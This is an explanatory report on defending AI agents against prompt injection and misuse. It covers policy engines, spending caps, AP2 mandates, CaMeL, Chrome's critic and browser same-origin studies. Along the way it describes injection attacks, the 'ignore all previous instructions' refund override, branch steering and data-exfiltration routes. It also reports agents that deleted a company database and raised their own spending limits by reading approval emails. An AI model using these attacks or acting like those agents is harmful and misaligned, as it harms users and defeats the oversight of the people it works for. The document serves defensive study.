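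If an attacker can take over a cloud environment in three hours, a review the next morning comes too late. A developer can use quick checks to pause a suspicious task, then investigate more slowly to connect it with other accounts. But a ban only removes access to the developer's own service. Anthropic banned a user who had built a phone surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, but the finished platform ran on local models and kept working.

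Stolen accounts make misuse harder to see. One hacktivist, an attacker with political aims, ran a month-long campaign entirely on API keys stolen from other customers. These keys are the codes that give software access to Claude, and the attacker's requests were mixed with the owners' own. A developer who judged only an account's history might blame the owner, or miss the attack because most of the activity was legitimate.

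### The cost to legitimate users

Security professionals also scan networks, test credentials that look stolen and write code that exploits flaws, usually with the system owner's permission, which the developer often can't see. One of the ShinyHunters attackers claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) from two companies the attacker had also extorted. A safeguard that blocked everything those attackers did would also block a lot of legitimate work.

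Even an accurate detector can flag more innocent users than guilty ones, because most users are innocent. Suppose 100 users in a million are criminals, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 criminals and about 1,000 innocent people, so about one flagged user in twelve would be a criminal. Automatically banning every flagged user would be unfair. The developer could pause the riskiest actions and have a person review the account before banning it, but reviews take time, and an innocent customer may be unable to finish urgent work in the meantime.

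Judging a series of actions also reduces the user's privacy. The developer can connect this week's request with last month's only by keeping some record of both, and a personal agent's records may include the user's mail and purchases. The Frontier Model Forum lists monitoring that preserves privacy as an open research problem and expects it to become harder as agents take on longer tasks with several sub-agents.

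Developers can reduce the burden on security professionals by verifying their identity and giving them wider access, as Google did when it first offered Gemini 4 Argon to selected cyber defenders. But this wider access gives criminals a new target. Anthropic reports that criminals have tried to reach restricted models through AI suppliers, evaluators and trusted-access programmes, so developers have to keep monitoring approved accounts for takeovers.

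## Permissions, spending limits and rules enforced outside the model

Developers can't train away every mistake or screen out every dishonest user, so they also use ordinary software to limit what an agent can do. This software can block an action even when the model's reasoning supports it.

### How a policy engine decides

A policy engine sits between the model and its tools. When the model calls a tool to buy something, the engine intercepts the request before it reaches the payment tool and checks it against the developer's rules. According to Díaz and colleagues, these rules can depend on the risk of the action (whether it costs money or is irreversible), the current context, and the steps that led up to it, such as whether the agent has just read untrusted data. The engine then allows the action, blocks it or requires the user's confirmation.

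In Google's example, the engine blocks any purchase over $500 and asks the user about purchases between $100 and $500. Suppose an agent that buys printer supplies proposes three purchases in separate tasks:

- **$60 for a set of cartridges.** The engine allows the purchase and the agent pays.
- **$240 for four sets.** The engine pauses and asks the user. The office may be stocking up, or the agent may have misread the quantity.
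- **$900 for a new printer.** The engine blocks the purchase. If the user really wants the printer, they have to buy it themselves or change the limit.

A planted email claiming that the office urgently needs the printer might lead the model to attempt the purchase, but the engine would still block it because the rule depends only on the amount. The developer can test the rule in advance with amounts just above and below each threshold. It is safer for the engine to take the total from the shop's checkout than from the model, which could misread the page and report a $600 order as $60.

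Under these rules, the engine would allow fifteen purchases of $60, even though they also total $900. An attacker who knew the thresholds could split a large order into smaller ones, and an agent could also overspend by accident if it kept retrying a payment that had already gone through.

To close the gap, the engine has to track total spending. If it applies the same thresholds to the agent's monthly total, it allows the first $60 purchase, asks for approval of the second, which would bring the total to $120, and blocks the ninth, which would bring it to $540. The total also has to include spending by all the user's agents, or two agents could each spend up to the limit.

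Some commercial products have had the same gap. In August 2026, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare announced agent wallets whose controls limit single payments but not a series of them, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026). EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* reported that Amazon Web Services had added budget and time controls to its payment service for agents by October.

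### Permissions that follow the task

Least privilege traditionally means giving a program a fixed set of permissions that covers its job. A general-purpose agent has no single job, so a fixed set would have to cover everything a user might ask for. Google therefore wants an agent's permissions to depend on its current task.

In the cartridge errand, the agent could start with permission only to search the mailbox, then get permission to pay one shop, and finally to send one message to Mike. If it read a planted email during the search, it couldn't forward any receipts then because it couldn't yet send mail. The planted instruction might still influence the agent when it later wrote to Mike, so the last permission should cover only Mike's address.

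Willison worried that working out which permissions each task needs would take another layer of AI, which an injection could also influence. Díaz and colleagues partly address this by requiring an enforceable maximum for each agent's permissions. If ordinary software sets that maximum, a model can choose fewer permissions for each task but can't exceed the maximum, even if it has been fooled.

### Identities and credentials

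An agent that logs in as its user has all of the user's access, and the service can't distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. Giving the agent its own identity solves both problems. Google's training exercise *Build a Secure Agent with Model Armor and Identity* has developers give a customer-service agent its own identity and limit its access to a single dataset. Osmani's *Lesson 10* advises companies to create, renew and retire these identities as they would any other account.

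An agent proves its identity or authority to a service with a credential, such as an access token. A credential should work only for certain actions and expire quickly, so that a stolen one soon becomes useless. At PocketOS, an agent found a token created for managing web domains and used it to delete the company's database. Restricting what the token could do would have mattered more than making it expire quickly, because the deletion took nine seconds and even a token that expired after five minutes could have allowed the same damage.

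A credential that suited one task when the user approved it can be too broad for a later one. Aashis Luitel gives an example in Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The shop accepts the order because the agent presents a valid token, which the user may have approved weeks earlier. The shop can't see the instruction not to buy, which never leaves the agent provider's systems. If the agent had received a new token for this task that allowed searching but not checkout, the shop would have refused the order.

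Users also need to be able to inspect and revoke an agent's permissions. Revocation prevents further actions but doesn't undo earlier ones, so it only helps if someone notices the problem in time. Short-lived credentials provide some protection even if nobody notices.

Finally, an agent must not be able to widen its own access. Jones (2026) reported in *AI Agents Raised Crypto Spending Limits in Controlled Tests* that agents tested by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale raised their own cryptocurrency spending limits by getting into the emails used for approval. The cartridge agent can read its user's email, so the confirmation code that protects its spending limit should be sent somewhere the agent can't reach.

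### The $10,000 refund

In August 2026, Google released an open-source customer-service agent to demonstrate several of these controls. Saboo and Dong (2026) explain in *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* that its design assumes an attacker can trick the model. The agent normally reads a customer's return request, writes a short program to calculate any deduction, records the refund in a database and sends a confirmation.

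In the attack, a customer with a $149 order tells the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $10,000. The customer also asks it to run a program that prints the server's environment variables, settings that often include passwords and API keys. Saboo and Dong argue that adding "Never refund more than the order total" to the prompt wouldn't solve the problem, because an injection can bypass that rule and a model update can change how well the agent follows it. Instead, they put three checks outside the model.

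**Signatures.** Each agent has its own cryptographic key, and the database accepts a change only if it carries a valid signature from that key. In the setup Google recommends, the key never leaves tamper-resistant hardware, so the agent can use it but can't leak it. If an intruder later changes a $149 refund to $10,000 directly in the database, the signature no longer matches and an audit raises an alert. But signatures don't stop the customer's attack, because a deceived agent would validly sign the $10,000 refund. Help Net Security's *Google's $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* describes the benefit of signatures more narrowly, as showing which agent made a change and revealing later tampering.

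The program the agent writes runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no network access and a five-second time limit. It can't read the server's passwords or send anything to the attacker.

The gateway is the layer that stops the payout. It is ordinary software that checks the customer's message before the model reads it, and checks each database change before it happens.

Saboo and Dong's sample code for the gateway also shows how easily a rule can fail. Its list of suspicious phrases includes "ignore previous instructions" and "10,000.00", but the customer in the example writes "Ignore all previous instructions" and "$10,000", so neither phrase matches and the message reaches the model. Only the next rule stops the attack, by blocking any change to an order that doesn't contain "149.00".

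That rule looks for those characters anywhere in the command and doesn't compare the amounts as numbers. It would block a correct refund of $134.10 after a 10% deduction, although calculating deductions is part of the agent's job. It would allow a refund of $10,149.00 because it contains the same characters. The sample's four automated tests don't catch either error because none uses such an amount.

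This is demonstration code, and the flaws are easy to fix. A real system should look up the price of the order, subtract any earlier refunds, and compare the result numerically with the requested refund, so that a customer can't claim $149 twice. Software reliably applies even a badly written rule, so developers need to test legitimate requests and near misses as well as obvious attacks.

### How AP2 records what a user authorised

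When an agent buys something, an ordinary payment record shows that money moved but not what the user agreed to. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to record that agreement too. More than 60 firms supported its launch, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*.

AP2 relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has authorised. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds, checkout mandates and payment mandates. The shop verifies the checkout mandate, which covers what the agent may buy. The company that supplies the card details verifies the payment mandate, and sometimes the card network does too.

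If the user is present, they approve the exact basket and payment. If not, they can approve limits in advance. The cartridge errand would then work as follows:

1. The agent drafts a mandate to buy cartridges from the usual shop for no more than $60.
2. The user reviews and approves it on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software with no language model involved. The mandate names the agent's key, so another agent can't use it.
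3. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a record of the contents and price.
4. The agent signs a second, "closed" mandate for that exact basket.
5. The shop and the card provider use deterministic code to check that the signatures are valid and that the purchase is within the user's limits.
6. The agent receives signed receipts for the order and the payment.

The closed mandates include a code calculated from the shop's record of the basket. If anyone changes the basket afterwards, the code no longer matches. AP2 also recommends that a mandate expire as soon as the task allows. The sample mandate in its documentation permits up to $200 at one shop and lasts for an hour.

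AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits a user can set. These are the most relevant to the cartridge errand:

| Limit | What it restricts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Amount range | The size of each payment | No more than $60 |
| Budget | The total of repeated payments | No more than $600 |
| Agent recurrence | How often the agent may pay, and how many times | Monthly, up to 12 times |
| Allowed payees | Who may receive the money | The usual cartridge shop |
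| Execution date | When the payment may take place | During 2027 |

The budget prevents overspending through many small purchases, provided that whoever checks the mandate keeps a running total. But the documentation could cause errors. It requires the maximum payment to be a whole number of cents, so $200 is 20000, but one of its examples gives the maximum as 100.50. A developer who read 20000 as dollars would allow a hundred times what the user approved.

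A valid mandate also doesn't guarantee a good purchase. The agent drafts the mandate and may misread the request, leaving the user to spot the mistake. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) points out that someone who asks for a holiday under $3,000 has approved a budget but not every choice the agent makes within it. The protocol records the terms an agent accepts and stops higher-risk choices until a person approves them. In the cartridge errand, it could record that a $55 set was non-returnable, which a $60 limit would not reveal.

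If the user disputes a purchase, the mandates and receipts can show what each party saw, but AP2 doesn't specify how to resolve the dispute. Luitel argues that resolving it requires records linking the user, the agent and the task across the agent's provider, the shop and the payment service. AP2 supplies part of that link, but only for purchases that use it, so an agent that pays with a card saved in the user's shop account creates no mandate. In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, which would generally require agents acting for users to keep records of what they do. Luitel notes that the bill wouldn't expressly require a verifiable link between the companies' records.

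### From Gemini Spark to Tasks

Google announced its plans for agent spending in May 2026, along with the personal agent Gemini Spark. Josh Woodward, the Google vice president who runs the Gemini app, compared the planned spending limits to those on a teenager's first debit card (VentureBeat, 2026). At launch, Spark would make no purchase without the user's review. Later, users would be able to specify brands, products and spending limits, and Spark could automatically make any purchase that met them. Google planned to use AP2 for this.

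Google renamed its Spark agent "Tasks" in October, according to *Gemini can now handle task requests for free* (Steele, 2026). *Put Gemini to work for you* (Woodward, 2026) announced on 17 November that Tasks was now free in six countries, with more features starting in the United States. The agent can now make purchases through AP2, and users can set a hard spending cap in advance, according to *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (Newsroom America, 2026). American Express, Mastercard and Visa help secure payments on supported cards with digital tokens that replace the card number.

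US users can review the agent's purchases on a new page in Google Wallet. As of 19 November, the page was available on the web and in the iPhone app but not in the Android app, according to *Google Wallet adds Agents for Gemini purchases, starting with US profiles* (Rao and AssembleDebug, 2026).

Google has therefore delivered the spending cap and AP2 payments it promised, but it is less clear whether it has delivered the rest. Newsroom America doesn't mention limits by brand or product, or specify whether the cap applies to each purchase or to the total. Google also designed Gemini to ask for confirmation before critical steps such as clicking "Buy", so fully automatic purchasing doesn't yet seem to be the norm. *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026) adds that the agent sometimes hands the final click back to the user. Woodward acknowledged that the agent still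 made mistakes after testing, so the cap still matters if a user approves one without noticing.

### Objections to fixed rules

Fixed rules are hard to write for an agent with a web browser, because it can do almost anything a person can do online. Díaz and colleagues concede that comprehensive policies for so many actions are complex and hard to scale. The policy engine may also receive a purchase only as a click at a certain point on the screen.

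Developers can reduce this problem by writing rules about effects, such as spending money or deleting data, and by requiring approval for any action whose effects are unknown. They can also enforce a rule at a point that every action of a certain kind must pass through. For example, a limit on the payment card applies whether the agent pays through a connector, a form or a button the developers didn't anticipate. This second approach works well for money, which moves through a few well-controlled channels, but less well for information, which an agent can disclose in an email, a web search or a comment on a shared document.

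Tight permissions can also make recurring tasks tedious. A user who orders cartridges every month won't want to approve each order, and VentureBeat observes that frequent approval requests limit how much an agent can do on its own.

A standing permission with narrow limits can avoid most of these requests. With the AP2 limits in the table, the agent could order cartridges every month without asking, and even a hijacked agent could spend no more than $600 at one familiar shop. But the permission lasts for a year, and short-lived credentials are safer. If the user sold the printer and forgot to revoke the permission, it would remain valid. For cartridges the convenience is probably worth the risk, but a standing permission to pay any new supplier would be much more dangerous.

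The hardest objection to answer is that fixed rules don't account for context. An agent that reads a report and then emails a summary of it may be doing the user's task or leaking information, and a fixed rule can't distinguish the two.

The checkpoint Google previewed in November includes a model that can judge context, according to Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview*. The design came from research by Eugene Bagdasarian and Lillian Tsai, according to UMass' *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*. An attacker could fool this model as well as the agent, so it is safest to let it block actions that the fixed rules allow but never permit actions that they forbid.

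Even a good judge may miss a leak that resembles the task. Suppose the user asks the agent to send the summary to "everyone on the project", and a planted line in the report adds an outsider's address to the project list. Sending the email matches the user's request, and the outsider appears to be on the project. To catch this, the software would need to record that the address came from the report and not from the user or their contacts.

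## Keeping untrusted content away from the decision to act

Several newer designs try to prevent the component that authorises actions from receiving any text an attacker could have written. The stricter designs give stronger protection but complete fewer tasks.

### The dual-model pattern

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing an agent's work between two language models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never sees outside content. The quarantined model reads emails and web pages but has no tools, and the designer assumes an attacker could take it over at any moment. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes material between the two models.

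Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The controller fetches the email and stores it under a label, such as $VAR1. The privileged model requests a summary of $VAR1, so the controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the result as $VAR2. The privileged model then instructs the controller to display $VAR2. If the email contains an instruction to delete the user's messages, the quarantined model reads it but can't delete anything. The privileged model could delete the messages, but it receives only the labels.

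Willison allowed one exception. The quarantined model may send back a choice from a fixed list, such as "invoice" or "newsletter", once the controller has checked that it is on the list. *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types* (2025) extends this to numbers and yes/no answers, which can't contain an instruction either. In the cartridge errand, the privileged model could receive the answer that the shop has no stock and change its plan. The answer could still be false if someone had planted a lie about the stock.

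Willison described the proposal as "pretty bad" because it would be complicated to build and less pleasant to use. Google DeepMind later pointed out another flaw. If the user asks the agent to write to Mike at the address in his last email, the quarantined model has to find that address, and a planted line in the email could make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model's plan would be unchanged, but the message would go to the attacker.

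Security researchers describe this as the difference between control flow, which is the actions a program takes and their order, and data flow, which is the values those actions use. The dual-model pattern protects only the control flow.

### The cartridge errand in CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, is designed to protect both. As Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains, the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. It writes the whole program before the system reads any outside content. For the cartridge errand, the program might look like this:

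```
messages = search_mail("cartridge receipt", last_month)
items = ask_quarantined_model("Which cartridges, and how many?", messages)
order = place_order(usual_shop, items)
send_email(to=contacts["Mike"], body=order.delivery_date)
```

Ordinary software called an interpreter runs the program. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, the interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. These tags are the "capabilities" in CaMeL's full name, Capabilities for Machine Learning. A value inherits the tags of whatever produced it, so if "messages" includes a stranger's email, "items" is untrusted as well. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a set of rules and can allow the call, refuse it, or ask the user to approve it.

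The search may return both the real receipt and the planted email, in which the attacker asks for recent receipts to "register a warranty". The quarantined model may follow the planted instruction, but it has no mail tool. The program has no step that forwards receipts, and the email can't add one because the program was complete before the search began.

The attacker can still try to corrupt the order. If the planted email lists forty cartridges, the quarantined model might return that number. The tag on "items" would show that the value came partly from a stranger's message, so a rule could make the interpreter ask the user before ordering.

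The delivery date can go to Mike without approval, because his address came from the user's contacts. If the program tried to send him the whole receipt, the interpreter could block it because the receipt's tag didn't list him as a permitted reader. Tags would also show that the outsider's planted address came from the project report.

The Frontier Model Forum classes this protection as deterministic, but the guarantee covers only what the rules specify, and someone has to write and maintain them. CaMeL also won't correct the privileged model's own mistakes. If the model misreads the request and looks up the wrong Mike, the interpreter will treat the address as trusted and send the message.

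The design may also improve privacy. Extracting an item from a receipt is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model could be small enough to run on the user's device. The company hosting the privileged model would then see the request but none of the mail.

### How much CaMeL costs in completed tasks

AgentDojo, the usual test for these systems, has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals across office work, Slack, banking and travel. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) report that CaMeL initially completed 67% of tasks under a strict policy that refuses any tool call with untrusted data in its inputs. They argue that many failures came from treating all untrusted data as equally dangerous.

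*SecureClaw* (2026) later tested an adapted version of CaMeL. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, or 30%. SecureClaw, the competing system that the paper introduces, completed 59 tasks and let through a small share of attacks. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's code to fit their test, which may have caused it to fail some tasks, so the drop from 67% to 30% doesn't mean that CaMeL got worse.

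*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) traces much of CaMeL's lost usefulness to its rules. With the rules on, the system blocked every attack but completed far fewer legitimate tasks. With them off, some injections succeeded, so separating the two models wasn't enough on its own. The same study reports near-perfect security with no loss of usefulness for another system, RANDORI, so the loss may depend more on CaMeL's particular design than on the general idea of tracking data.

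Other researchers have extended CaMeL. *CaMeLoT* uses temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, to check a program before it runs. For the cartridge errand, this check could show that the agent never pays before it has a price and that Mike always gets a message after a successful order. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies CaMeL to several agents working together. The agents completed substantially fewer tasks when each was protected separately, and extending the protection to the whole group generally caused a smaller further drop.

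Tallam and Miller list several weaknesses that better rules alone won't fix. CaMeL assumes that the user's request is safe, so it would write a program to carry out the attacker's prompt that the Anthropic employee pasted in, although a rule might still stop the credentials from leaving. A program can also leak information indirectly. If it loads a web page once for every receipt in the mailbox, the page's owner can count the receipts by counting the loads. A large company with hundreds of tools would also have to keep hundreds of rules consistent.

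### When the plan depends on what the agent reads

CaMeL works well for the cartridge errand because the privileged model can predict every step. A request such as "deal with whatever the office manager's email asks for" is much harder because the right plan is in the email, which the privileged model isn't allowed to read.

One AgentDojo task tells the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it precisely. When *The LLMbda Calculus* ran this task with the rules off, the privileged model wrote a loop that let the quarantined model's answers select any of the available tools. This made the task possible, but it in effect rebuilt an ordinary agent inside the program and gave an attacker a way around the separation.

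CaMeL's original evaluation excluded a similar case, in which a document directs the agent to make a payment, from the attacks CaMeL promised to stop. Other systems that track data also fail on such cases. *The LLMbda Calculus* concludes that this is a limit of the whole approach, which seems right. If a user has delegated the decision to a document, software can't use the document's origin to tell a legitimate instruction from a planted one. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, which presents the patterns that Willison contrasted with Google's framework, accepts this limit openly. Its patterns deliberately prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

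An agent that operates a screen normally looks at each page before deciding where to click, so it seems to need this freedom all the time. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found that much of the work is more predictable than this suggests. Their privileged model writes a program with many branches before it sees the screen. One branch might handle a browser that is already open, and another might handle a cookie notice. A quarantined model then looks at the screen and answers questions that determine which branch runs.

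About half of the steps in these programs are fallbacks that never run. The programs average 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and five calls for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo. The system uses 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent.

Foerster and colleagues report that the system retained up to 57% of a leading model's performance. They tested it on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without the protection, and allowed the protected version five attempts at each. It completed 28% on the first attempt. The 57% figure assumes that something can identify the successful attempt, but by then a failed attempt may already have ordered the wrong cartridges. The choice of planning model had the largest effect on the results, so newer models may do considerably better.

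Attackers could also use a technique that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Suppose the program includes the step "if there is a cookie notice, close it", and an attacker puts a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The quarantined model finds the fake notice, the agent clicks on it, and the browser opens the attacker's site. The attacker has misled the agent about what it was looking at without adding any step to the program.

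CaMeL's rules are hard to apply here because "click at this point" has no fixed meaning that software could check. Foerster and colleagues therefore tried comparing the quarantined model's answer with the page's underlying code, and asking a second model to verify the answer. The comparison stopped fake notices in simple image advertisements but failed on interactive ones. The second model couldn't reliably catch fake notices without also blocking legitimate clicks.

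### Chrome's checker

Google drew partly on CaMeL for the agent in its Chrome browser but made a different compromise. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) described the design in December 2025, and Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) reported the launch of the feature, called auto browse, on 28 January.

In CaMeL, the model that plans the task never sees a web page. Chrome's planner reads pages as it goes, so it can adapt to unexpected ones, but a page can also hijack it. Google trains the planner to resist injections and runs a classifier on every page the agent sees. It also adds a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, which checks each action the planner proposes before the browser carries it out.

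The critic sees the user's goal and metadata about the proposed action, but no unfiltered web content. If the user has asked for cartridges and the planner proposes adding some to the shop's basket, the critic should approve. If a product review has led the planner to propose opening the user's bank account, the critic should veto the action. The critic then gives the planner feedback so that the planner can try again. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

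The critic is hard for an attacker to influence directly because it doesn't see page content, but it also lacks the information it would need to detect some harmful actions. If the shop's "Continue" button starts a monthly subscription, the metadata might show only a click on "Continue" at the right shop, which fits the user's goal. The critic also may not know that the planner's four packs contain sixteen cartridges. More context from the page would help it catch these errors but would also give attackers a way to influence it.

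Parker doesn't specify exactly what the metadata contains. If it includes the planner's own explanation of an action, a hijacked planner could supply a misleading one. The feedback after a veto could also help such a planner find a version of the action that the critic accepts.

The critic is a language model, so Willison's objection to securing AI with more AI applies to it, though not to CaMeL's interpreter. But Chrome's design still lets the agent respond to what it finds on a page, which everyday tasks often require.

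### Limits on where the agent can go

Chrome's other main layer limits the sites the agent can use. It builds on the same-origin policy, a basic rule of web security that stops code on one origin (roughly, one website) from reading or changing another. If a user has a bank and a malicious page open in separate tabs, the policy stops the malicious page from accessing the bank's. An agent that can read both tabs and type into either could carry data between them.

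With Google's Agent Origin Sets, Chrome keeps two lists of origins for each task, one that the agent may only read and one where it may also click and type. If a page contains a frame (a section loaded from elsewhere, such as an advertisement) whose origin is on neither list, the browser doesn't show that frame to the model. For the cartridge errand, a page of printer reviews could be read-only, but the shop would have to be on the list that allows clicking and typing.

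A gating function decides which origins are relevant to the task. Like the critic, it receives no untrusted web content, and the planner can't add an origin without its approval. Before the planner visits a new site, a variant of the critic checks that the site is relevant. Ordinary software restricts the web addresses that the model writes to known, public ones, because an address could contain private data.

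These limits would stop a hijacked shopping agent from reaching the user's bank. They offer much less protection when one allowed site contains both the attack and its target. If the cartridge agent uses webmail, the planted email, the old receipts and the "Forward" button are all on the same origin. The agent must also be able to type there, because it has to write to Mike. The whole warranty attack could therefore happen on an approved site, leaving the other layers to stop it, including Chrome's requests for confirmation before the agent sends a message. A shop with customer reviews has a similar problem, since an attacker could use a review to tell the agent to post the user's address as a reply.

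### What Chrome runs and how Google tests it

Google first launched only part of the design. Parker explained that this version tracked only the origins where the agent could both read and act, with no separate read-only list, because Google wanted to see how the limits affected real tasks. In April, Bawa (2026) wrote in *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* that the team was adjusting the layers based on real use.

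*Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) reports that the critic was part of auto browse by August. It describes the limits on origins as work Google was still extending to agents and doesn't mention a read-only list.

Chromium (2025) is the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome. In a copy of its source code from June 2026, the control on moving between origins and the prompt before sensitive sites were on by default, but two settings for confirming a move to a new origin were off. Google can change these defaults remotely for some or all users, so the code doesn't show what any one person's browser does. The public evidence shows that Chrome has the critic and some form of origin control, but not that it has the two separate lists.

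To test the layers, Google generates malicious websites in an isolated environment and checks whether they can derail the agent. It starts with attacks written by security researchers and uses language models to produce variations. It prioritizes attacks that could reach many people, such as through advertisements or social media posts, and attacks that could do lasting harm, such as stealing credentials. Engineers use the attack success rate to see whether a change has weakened the defences, but Parker doesn't give the rate.

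Google also pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for a serious breach. The Hacker News' *Google Adds Layered Defenses to Chrome* (2025) lists three kinds of injection that qualify: those that make the agent take a rogue action without confirmation, extract sensitive data without giving the user a real chance to object, or bypass a safeguard that should have stopped them. Including the third kind is useful because it rewards researchers for finding a hole in one layer even if another layer would have prevented the harm.

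### Seven browsers and the same-origin policy

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026), Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington examined whether browser agents preserve the barrier between sites. They built test websites and tested them by hand in seven products in late January and early February 2026, asking each agent to summarise pages, answer questions and fill in text boxes. They assumed that some prompt injections would succeed and looked at what the rest of the browser would then prevent.

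ChatGPT Atlas appears twice in the table because its Agent Mode behaved very differently from its ordinary mode.

| Product | Reads frames from other sites | Reads hidden passwords | Types when the user asks | Types when the page asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | No | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | No | With permission | With permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | If logged in | Yes | Yes |
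| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Except passwords | No |

Four products let the agent both read a frame from another site and type into the page, so a successful injection can steal information. In the researchers' example, a malicious page contains a frame from the user's bank. When the user asks for a summary, the agent follows hidden instructions to include the frame's contents and type the summary into a form that automatically submits it to the attacker. Banks often prevent other sites from framing their pages, so the reverse attack, in which a malicious advertisement steals information from the page around it, is more worrying.

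Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out both versions against Atlas in Agent Mode. They didn't find a working injection for Chrome, Claude or Comet, whose models refused a simple instruction on the page. But they hadn't tried to write a sophisticated one, so these refusals are weak evidence of how the models would respond to a determined attacker. They also showed that Claude for Chrome could run its own code inside a frame from another site, which would be particularly dangerous if an attacker gained control of the agent.

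Several agents also mixed information from different sites in their chat history, a weakness that an attacker could exploit without injection. After visiting a series of test pages about a fictional Alice, Comet could list all the animals that Alice had claimed to like on any of them. In the same way, a fake bank page could plant a false phone number in an agent's memory.

Chrome's result is surprising because Google announced in December that frames from unrelated origins would be hidden from the model. The missing read-only list may explain the result, but the researchers tested both summaries and auto browse, and the origin limits may not apply to both. They also noted that Google hadn't explained how it judges an origin's relevance, or how well that judgement withstands malicious input.

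Google, Microsoft and Brave engaged with the findings. A University of Washington news release says that OpenAI and Perplexity declined the report and that Anthropic and Firefox didn't respond. OpenAI's reason was that the researchers had no end-to-end injection attack. The study's point was that a browser shouldn't depend on the model for a barrier the browser used to enforce itself, whereas OpenAI's reason makes sense if resisting injections is the model's job. The paper advises users to avoid agentic browsers for now, while the researchers' project page recommends caution.

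A second study, *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026), supports the main finding. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that existing products often moved data between sites in violation of the policy, even when nobody was attacking. They built a safeguard called SOPGuard into BrowserOS, an open-source browser, and report that it enforced the policy with little delay and without making the agent less useful.

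### Choosing how strictly to separate

Enforcing the old policy without exceptions would break many useful tasks. In the cartridge errand, the agent has to copy a product name from the user's mail to a shop and a delivery date from the shop back to the mail. The browser therefore has to identify which transfers the user wants. For this errand, a fixed plan with tagged data could allow those two transfers and block the rest of the receipt from being sent anywhere.

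A request to find a good replacement printer is less predictable, because what the agent reads on one site affects where it should look next. Chrome's arrangement suits this task better, provided the agent has read-only access while it researches. Once the user has chosen a printer, the purchase can follow a fixed plan, with the model and price limit coming from the user and not from a review page.

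Tallam and Miller similarly suggest making checks stricter for riskier actions. Under their proposal, an agent could list calendar events after a basic check on where the data came from. Moving a file to a shared folder would require a quick confirmation if any of the inputs were untrusted, and sending an email or transferring money would require the full set of checks. This should allow some of the tasks that CaMeL's strict policy refuses, provided the tags on untrusted data carry over from one step to the next.

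## Stopping private data from leaving

A hijacked agent may read every receipt in a user's mailbox, but the attacker gains nothing until that data reaches a place the attacker can see. A developer can therefore protect private data even after a planted instruction has fooled the model, by limiting what the agent can read and where it can send data.

### How data gets out

The most obvious route is a message. In the warranty attack, the agent emails the user's receipts to the attacker.

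A web address can also carry data. When software opens a page, even a blank one, it sends the site the full address, which sites commonly log. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that an attacker can trick a model into requesting an address with private text added to the end, then read the text in the site's log.

An image link in the agent's answer can leak data in the same way as soon as the app displays it. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes a case from May 2026 in which Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval. The message never left the user's account, but when the user opened it, its images loaded from outside sites, and the image addresses could carry links for downloading the user's files.

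An agent can also leak data by uploading it to a service the developer has approved, if the attacker has an account there. In a less obvious case, a researcher leaked a client list from Notion's agent through its web search tool, which accepted full web addresses as well as search terms.

### Sources, sinks and the lethal trifecta

OpenAI uses source-sink analysis to look for dangerous combinations. It defines a source as a way to influence the agent, and a sink as a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In the cartridge errand, the sources include incoming email and product reviews, and the sinks include the mail tool, the payment tool and the ability to open a web address. For each pair, the developer asks what someone who controlled the source could do with the sink. For example, a planted review could lead the agent to make a bad purchase with the payment tool, and a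 malicious email could get it to leak receipts through the mail tool.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) proposed a simpler test for the risk of data theft. An agent is in danger if it can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. One connector can supply all three. For example, GitHub's connector could read public comments from anyone, open private code and publish proposed changes that outsiders could see.

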